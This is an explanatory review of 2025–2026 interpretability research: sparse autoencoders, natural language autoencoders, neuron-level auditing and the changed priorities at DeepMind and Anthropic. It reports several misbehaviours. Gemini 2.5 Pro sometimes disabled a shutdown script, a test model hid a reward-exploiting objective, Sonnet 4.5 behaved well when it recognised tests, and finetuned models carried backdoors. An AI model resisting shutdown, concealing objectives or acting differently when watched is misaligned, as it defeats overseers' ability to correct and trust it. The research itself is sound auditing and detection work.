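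Matryoshka SAEs were still among the designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features that Korznikov and colleagues planted. They found a few more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. They also don't guarantee that different training runs will find the same features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

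Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did better on *SynthSAEBench*, a more realistic synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many of them form hierarchies, like "animal" and "dog", or tend to occur together. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of the five designs tested, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the features they matched most closely. Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

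The F1 score measures the quality of an SAE's latents, not how many of the features they cover. These SAEs had 4,096 latents, so with one latent per feature they could cover at most a quarter of the features. The team deliberately made them too small to cover every feature, because SAEs for language models probably are too.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, even on how closely the SAE's directions matched the known features. The teams used different training settings, and neither team explains the disagreement, so it isn't clear which design an auditor should prefer.

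### Is synthetic data a fair test?

Defenders of SAEs can object that artificial activations don't resemble real ones. Korznikov and colleagues' features, for example, occur independently and are crowded into 100 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. When 20 features are active and a latent's own feature has a strength of about 1, the other features can easily shift the latent's reading by 0.4 or more. TopK's large advantage on the team's synthetic data also did not carry over to real activations. The exact figure of 7% to 9% therefore shouldn't be applied to a language model.

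Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that synthetic data are the easy case, because every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that SAEs systematically miss concepts that don't fit their assumptions, such as ones that need several dimensions. A group of latents may still capture such a concept together, as Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* found with curved shapes, but someone reading latents one at a time could easily overlook it. Some researchers argue that superposition was misunderstood, which would make these tests less relevant.

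The most optimistic answer comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. All three had worked on HypotheSAEs. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions, larger and larger SAEs recover more and more of these, starting with the commonest. An SAE with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover feature $i$ if

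$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where the $p$'s are the features' frequencies in descending order and $C$ is a constant. A feature has to be common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

They tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, at the same 0.7 threshold that Paulo and Belrose used. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%. General concepts that disappeared as the dictionary grew could return. A latent for words starting with "a" got worse at medium sizes, then recovered at the largest. The drop vanished when the team allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents caused much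 of it.

These results fit the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. A small SAE contains mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently firing latents tended to have counterparts under every seed. Large SAEs have room for many rare features as well, and two of them can learn different ones. The new theory thus gives good reason to trust the common features in a dictionary, at least for embedding models. Nobody has yet tested its predictions on the residual stream of a chat model.

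The guarantee is weaker for rare features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features. SAEs did much better than this in simulations, but they still recovered the most common features first.

### When the SAE finds nothing

An incomplete dictionary does little harm to someone looking for hypotheses, who can test whatever turns up. It is a much bigger problem for an auditor who wants to show that a model has no hidden objective. If no latent for the objective fires, the model may not have the objective, but the dictionary may also lack the concept, another latent may have absorbed it, or the latent's description may be wrong.

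Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and the SAE would reveal one with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. After the SAE finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}.$$

If $d$ is 0.9, this is about 1%, which would be reassuring. If $d$ is 0.43, TopK's recovery rate on the planted features, it is 6%. If $d$ is 0.08, it is 9.3%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from the search.

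Nobody knows $d$ for a real objective in a real model. Researchers could estimate it by planting objectives and counting how many an SAE reveals, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. $d$ is probably lowest for behaviour that is rare in the SAE's training text. An auditor could raise it by training the SAE on text where the behaviour is common, but would already have to suspect the behaviour to choose that text.

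## Newer unsupervised tools: written explanations and single neurons

In 2026 researchers developed two alternatives to SAEs that aim to find concepts nobody has specified, without using a learned dictionary. The first is a language model trained to describe activations in English. The second uses the neurons of the model being studied, which much of the field had abandoned. Much of this work came from Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety problems.

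### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to three Claude models.

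Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h),$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text the verbaliser $V$ writes about it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to recover $h$ from the text. An SAE squeezes the activation through a few active latents, whereas an NLA squeezes it through fewer than 500 tokens of English.

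Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The activation takes the place of a word's vector in the verbaliser's prompt. A language model has never received a middle-layer activation in that position, so at first it produces nonsense.

The team therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each passage and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After the warm start alone, the two models typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

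After that, the two models train together:

1. The model under study, which doesn't change, reads some text and supplies a batch of activations.
2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector. The smaller the error, the higher the description's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely. In the NLAs for open models, each description competes with others of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, training encourages the first and discourages the third.
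5. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step towards the original activations.

A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

No one has to say what they are looking for. This helped when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples. A simple check for mismatched languages would probably have found them too, but only if someone had thought to run it.

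### Why good reconstructions can come from false text

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could learn a private code in which, for example, "banana" stands for legal documents. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

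An explanation written in plain English can still be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All of these are false, but training can reward such details because they would help a reconstructor. They make clear that the text is revealing someone's real name and even hint at its spelling.

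Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text describes the activation correctly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of one released NLA to test which of two texts led to a vector closer to the real activation. The NLA's own explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim replaced by a false one, the original won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. That is about one and a half standard errors above guessing, so the reconstructor may not distinguish the two at all. A human reader would do worse still, since they can't see the real activation. The test is weakened by treating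 the NLA's own explanation as the true account. If that explanation already contains several false claims, adding another may not make much difference.

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of true information that the loss doesn't reward. Suppose a text is compatible with several activations whose average is $\mu$. Since all the vectors have length 1, the lowest expected error the reconstructor can reach is

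$$2 - 2\|\mu\|.$$

If four equally likely activations point right, left, up and down, their average is zero, so the lowest possible error is 2. A verbaliser that correctly writes "horizontal" halves the possibilities, but the error is still 2 because right and left also average to zero.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right" and earns a reward. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It can still reward false wording because it too scores a text only by how well it helps recover the activation.

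### How much do NLAs invent?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations from their NLAs often contained false claims about the input text. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a particular historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

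Lek and colleagues report results that look considerably worse. They split explanations into separate claims and compared each with the text before the activation. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet given the same explanations, another language model picked the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

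The first of these figures probably overstates how much of the explanations is false. A correct claim that a model was planning to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the preceding text didn't support it. But claims of this kind are also the ones an auditor most wants to trust and is least able to check.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Writing quality declined in both studies.

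Anthropic's researchers read NLA explanations for themes and try to confirm anything important by other means. That is sensible if the NLA is only used to suggest hypotheses, much as SAE latents were in HypotheSAEs. This approach wouldn't be enough for someone who wanted to use a single explanation as evidence of what a model was thinking.

### Do the explanations help predict behaviour?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether explanations became more informative during training, using five kinds of test in which they could expect an activation to contain a known piece of information. Scores rose with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The team point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on every test. So the scores show that NLAs improve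 with training, but not that anyone needs an NLA to get the answers.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They looked for unexpected behaviour in language models, edited the prompts, and asked whether interpretability tools helped an AI agent predict how the behaviour would change. None of the tools helped, and according to Lek and colleagues, these included NLAs. The result is more credible because three of the four researchers had also worked on the original NLA paper.

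The evidence from steering is more favourable. When the model writes the rhyming couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, an NLA explanation also mentions a rabbit before the model starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no such effect on Opus 4.6.

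In a second experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the difference vector made odd answers much more common. Because the edit didn't name the answer they wanted, they took this as evidence that the explanation had captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can produce usable steering vectors, but not whether the original text accurately described a belief.

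### Auditing without the training data

The most important test of NLAs reuses the 2025 auditing game, in which a model has a hidden objective of exploiting reward model biases. Successful auditors had relied heavily on the planted training documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an NLA could help an auditor without access to them.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the planted objective. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor could question the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It then submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. To win, the auditor had to establish that the target had knowledge of reward model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it tended to put chocolate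 in recipes.

The team trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that didn't include the planted documents. This makes the test considerably harder for SAEs, because Anthropic's earlier auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained without them. The test is also more realistic, since nobody would know in advance which documents to include. The win rates without training data come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work.

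| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | won 12% to 15% of the time, against under 3% without | no reliable benefit |
| Pretraining text, including the planted documents | no benefit, since search alone worked well | no reliable benefit |
| All of the training data | won more often | no reliable benefit |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to show an odd habit and then read the NLA explanations across the target's reply. Some of them described the habit as a known reward model bias. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but it didn't have one for the idea that linked the habits. NLAs helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, but they didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits it found.

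In the second row, surprisingly, agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents that also had the later training data. The agents with both assumed that the problem had started in the later data and spent most of their searches there. An NLA helped them, but a better search strategy would have helped too.

This is the best evidence so far that an unsupervised tool can find a hidden objective that other interpretability tools and questioning the model nearly always miss. The set-up probably made the objective easier to find, though. The team trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward model bias. When they trained NLAs at their usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer might well have picked that later layer.

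It is also unclear where the NLA's information came from. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the planted documents. It may have detected a habit from the activation and drawn the explanation from its weights. This matters for any claim that the activation itself represented reward model bias, but makes little difference to an auditor who just needs a lead. Drawing on the verbaliser's weights may even be a useful way around the target's training to conceal its objective. Giving the verbaliser activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which lacks the planted objective, would help to show whether the information came from the activation or the verbaliser's weights.

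Finally, most audits failed, with a win rate of 12% to 15%, so a single audit that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Repeating the audit would help, but less than if the failures were independent.

### Cost, and reuse on finetuned models

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours. Running an NLA also takes far more compute than running a probe or an SAE, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce around five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations, and they rule out using NLAs to monitor every token while a model trains.

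They also tried finetuning verbalisers to answer specific questions about activations. A simpler method, training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and needed less compute. Simple baselines were similarly competitive with SAEs when researchers had a particular question.

An auditor may at least be able to reuse one NLA on several versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released NLAs to lightly finetuned versions of the models they were trained on, and the reconstructions mostly stayed good. They then subtracted the original model's activation from the finetuned model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference.

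This might not have worked, because NLAs are trained only on whole activations. The team first tried word analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best position, the descriptions included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted one. The team then tested models finetuned to conceal a secret word, and for most of these models the descriptions revealed it. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the auditor didn't have to ask the model anything. On models with emergent misalignment, the NLAs did better than a method that uses only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing two models.

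### The case for single neurons

The other alternative to SAEs requires no training at all. Each layer of a transformer contains a component called an MLP, made up of thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j.$$

This resembles an SAE's decoder, with $a_j$ in place of a latent's value and $v_j$ in place of its direction. Unlike an SAE's directions, the vectors $v_j$ are part of the model, so we don't have to ask whether they match something it uses. Researchers turned to SAEs because the inputs that activate a neuron often seem to have nothing in common.

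In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find one of the original examples of superposition, in which an image model's car detector appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay treats this as ordinary composition, because no later part of the network reads the car back out of those neurons. In the early work, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model were easy to interpret. After changes to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

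Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its old ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In 2023, by contrast, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

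The new estimate depends heavily on which activations one counts and how one groups them. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so including weaker activations makes it look less specialized. Someone also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. Cammarata regards the number as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why different things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but the same flexibility makes the claim hard to refute, because a person who looks for a connection between two uses of a neuron will often find one.

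*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports some firmer tests on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject. The team also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output, a description that covers only those may be good enough.

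It is less clear whether the same holds in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. A person trying to read every neuron that matters on a token would therefore have much more to read in the largest model.

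In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at how neurons affect the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", though it looks polysemantic if one compares only the inputs. Its automated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Arad and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between inputs and outputs in SAE latents.

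In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's figure, which concerns how many functions a neuron has across all texts. A neuron could have only one function at a time, but a different one in each context.

### Neurons as detectors

If neurons are readable, they should be useful for finding things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models, starting with detecting harmful text.

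A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons that matched the concept, without labelled examples, using three kinds of information about each neuron: the passages that activate it most strongly, an automated description, and a readout of what its output vector means from a tool called the J-lens. This avoids relying on the description alone, which had often led to the wrong SAE latent in AxBench.

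The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The pattern of 2025 therefore recurs, at least when the concept is known and labels are available. This is unsurprising, because a classifier's weights can be fitted to the task, while a neuron's function was fixed when the model was trained. More interpretable neurons would still have this disadvantage. Even if each neuron represented exactly one concept, none of those concepts would necessarily match the boundary between harmful and harmless text in a particular set of labels.

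But for someone without labels, the more relevant comparison is with keyword and similarity search, and the neurons did better than those. They would be a reasonable first detector for a new kind of misuse until there are enough examples to train a probe. Prompting a language model with the question is a stronger alternative than keyword or similarity search. In AxBench, this worked nearly as well as the trained methods, though it takes much more compute per text than reading neuron activations that the model has already computed.

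If a model's neurons are readable enough to select by description, an SAE is worth training only if it outperforms both those neurons and labelled probes.

### Neurons for steering and auditing

Shone and Dunlap steered the model by adding the output vectors of chosen neurons to its activations, which changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This departs from the 2025 pattern, as SAE latents had steered much worse than trained methods in AxBench. One likely reason is that the J-lens shows what a neuron's output vector means, and choosing SAE latents by their outputs had similarly improved steering.

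The auditing experiments come closer to discovery. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The neurons don't need to be matched up because, unlike the latents of separately trained SAEs, they keep their places when a model is finetuned. The finetuned models had backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model learns from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that finetuning tends to reuse functions that neurons learned in pretraining. If so, an auditor could describe the original model's neurons once and use those descriptions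 for every later version.

In the same comparison, most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide a model's hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how. A developer who looked only at the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

These audits still require the weights of both models, and researchers had planted most of the behaviours. Minder et al. and Kocher et al. had already found traces of planted behaviours with simpler comparisons. The case for neurons as a discovery tool will be stronger if they can reveal a behaviour that those comparisons miss.

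## How DeepMind and Anthropic changed their research priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both invested heavily in SAEs and have since changed what their interpretability teams work on. DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, and in December 2025 it announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Anthropic described its own change a year later and gave different reasons.

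### March 2025: less work on SAEs

Smith and colleagues based this decision on the harmful-intent experiment and other groups' poor results on probing, unlearning and steering. They noted that the few positive results with clear baselines mostly came from narrow settings, with concepts as simple as whether text is a regular expression (a search pattern used in programming). They gave little weight to any single failure, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best, but they reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods.

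The strength of this argument depends on what people had tested. Most early tests started from a concept someone had already named, which favours supervised methods. Smith and colleagues mentioned auditing and hypothesis generation as promising signs, but both lines of work were very new at the time.

The team's doubts about SAEs didn't rest only on benchmarks. Latents often fail to fire on text that contains their concept, weak activations often make no sense to a reader, and absorption leaves gaps in general latents. Smith and colleagues were pessimistic about fixing all of these faults, though they admitted it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

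The DeepMind team thought the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs were going to transform everything else in interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, they suspected that the field had over-invested. They said explicitly that they did not consider SAEs useless or think that everyone should stop working on them. They kept using SAEs themselves, especially to explore puzzling behaviour in a model. They could imagine returning to SAE research if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on SAEs' core faults.

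The team recommended that people who stayed with SAEs spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. They suggested instead taking a known fault, working out why it happens, changing the training and checking that the fault has shrunk. Their example was the Matryoshka SAE, which had substantially reduced absorption. The team itself planned to compare models before and after training, and to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that write out their reasoning.

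### December 2025: giving up on complete reverse-engineering

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the same team announced a broader change. They had aimed to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. They now wanted to work directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and to measure their progress on concrete tasks.

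Part of the reason was their own experience with SAEs. They had worked on them for much of 2024 and judged progress largely by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, they thought this had slowed them down a lot. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was never realistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. They felt that the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out had taught them little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They learned far more from practical tests, which SAEs mostly failed.

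They had also come to doubt that any method could completely reverse-engineer a network. Larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, and there is no sign that the error will disappear. When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Recent models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so there is much more computation to explain. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy heuristics. They think interpretability's successes so far have come from the readable part.

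The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now exploit flaws in their reward, detect when someone is testing them and sometimes behave deceptively, so researchers no longer have to study stand-ins for these problems in tiny models.

The change also widened the team's scope. The team defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand the model, and it now includes work that only uses internals or only aims at understanding. For example, a probe that monitors for misuse relies on internals without explaining much, while reading a model's written reasoning can explain its behaviour without using internals.

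The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. People who expect AGI much later have less reason to share this urgency, but Nanda and colleagues think that frequent tests against reality would speed up research even if AGI is that far off.

### How a pragmatic project runs

A focused project under this approach goes roughly as follows:

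1. Choose a goal that would matter for future AI systems, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop models from behaving differently when someone tests them.
2. Find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks the goal. A good one would convince the researchers, if they succeeded at it, that they had made progress on the goal itself.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering. Develop a new method only when these fail.
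4. Look for ways in which the proxy task could come apart from the goal, and change the task if it does.

A proxy task is much the same as a downstream task. The team chose the new name as a reminder that the task is only a stand-in. They added the North Star because work on a downstream task can produce a true result that doesn't matter.

In one project that the team supervised, Casademunt and Juang wanted to control what a model learns from data when a spurious cue can't be removed. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training. For their proxy task, they used data with a spurious cue in every example and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during finetuning. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

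The third step can end a project early. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. In the test, the model solves maths problems and learns that the computer will shut down before it has finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told in the prompt to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read its written reasoning, where it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

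They stopped there without examining any activations. The result is good evidence that the conflict between instructions mattered, although a clear instruction might also have overridden a mild preference for continuing. Palisade, a research group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

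### Exploration with a time limit

Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task. The researcher picks a setting likely to contain something important, such as the transcripts from a new model's training, and follows their curiosity for a fixed period. The DeepMind team aims to see within two weeks whether a direction is working. When the time is up, the researcher has to find an objective test of what they think they have learned. If they can't, the team recommends moving on or setting at most one more time limit.

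The test should also make sense to someone who doesn't care about interpretability. Nanda and colleagues give little weight to a claim that a latent has a causal effect and seems to represent awareness of being tested, judging by the texts that activate it. They would be more impressed if steering a model with a vector made from prompts about testing increased its rate of blackmail.

Nanda and colleagues give one example of SAEs succeeding. Obeso and Ferrando were using SAEs to study why language models make things up, and came across latents that seemed to fire on a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it. Other latents seemed to fire only if it didn't. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or claim ignorance about something simple. Many vectors could disrupt a model's answers in this way, but the search that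 found these latents hadn't used refusals to answer, so their link to refusal was a real prediction. That makes the finding a fairly good example of unsupervised discovery inside a model. Nanda and colleagues value it more as evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration than for what it revealed about made-up answers.

But exploration doesn't always need an SAE. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model by measuring how much their predictions differed at each token. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the base model had to continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well, which suggested that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when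 to steer it towards reconsidering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

After these experiences, the team regards SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but would rather build a dataset once it knows what it wants to study. This approach is consistent with most of the earlier evidence.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose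 to roughly 8%.

The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so it was in effect a difference of means with one example on each side.

SAEs should have had an advantage here. Two prompts never differ in only one respect, so the vector $v$ is really a sum,

$$v = e + c,$$

where $e$ is awareness of being tested and $c$ is everything else that distinguishes the two prompts. A good SAE would have a latent for $e$ alone. Nanda and colleagues say that when they worked on SAEs they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. SAEs did not beat the simple contrast, though they don't report by how much the SAE vectors fell short, or how the vectors were ranked. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same example to argue for the change in a talk to other researchers.

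The extra part $c$ also makes the 8% harder to interpret. If $c$ includes something that encourages good behaviour, subtracting it will make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote and call it an important confounder to check, though they don't think it happened. They also wonder whether the vector really captures awareness that a scenario is fictional.

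The confounder is more worrying because Lindsey's team found that many steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail. The vectors that did lead to blackmail may have removed a deeper awareness that the others left in place, or they may have carried something that promotes blackmail. The misbehaviour rate can't distinguish these explanations. If the team ranked the vectors by how much misbehaviour they revealed, a vector could even have ranked highest because it promoted misbehaviour. It would help to try the same vector on ordinary requests, where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model also behaved worse there, the vector would probably contain more than test awareness.

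The example shows that the 0% could not be taken at face value, and that a very simple method was enough to reveal this. Because the scenarios are contrived, neither figure is an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Nanda and colleagues also say that the steering only partly solved the problem.

It also shows how the two teams' approaches differ. According to Nanda and colleagues, the work began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. In another project, his group spent a month or two exploring what a chat model's "Assistant" character is before they had anything testable. Nanda and colleagues think this open-ended approach works for Lindsey's team because its members have excellent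 judgement and are among the first to examine each new frontier model, so they are likely to find something interesting. They doubt that most researchers are in that position.

### Anthropic's change in 2026

Lindsey described Anthropic's new priorities on 3 December 2026. The interpretability team's main project had been a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study model cognition at several levels of abstraction, whereas its earlier work had concentrated on small components.

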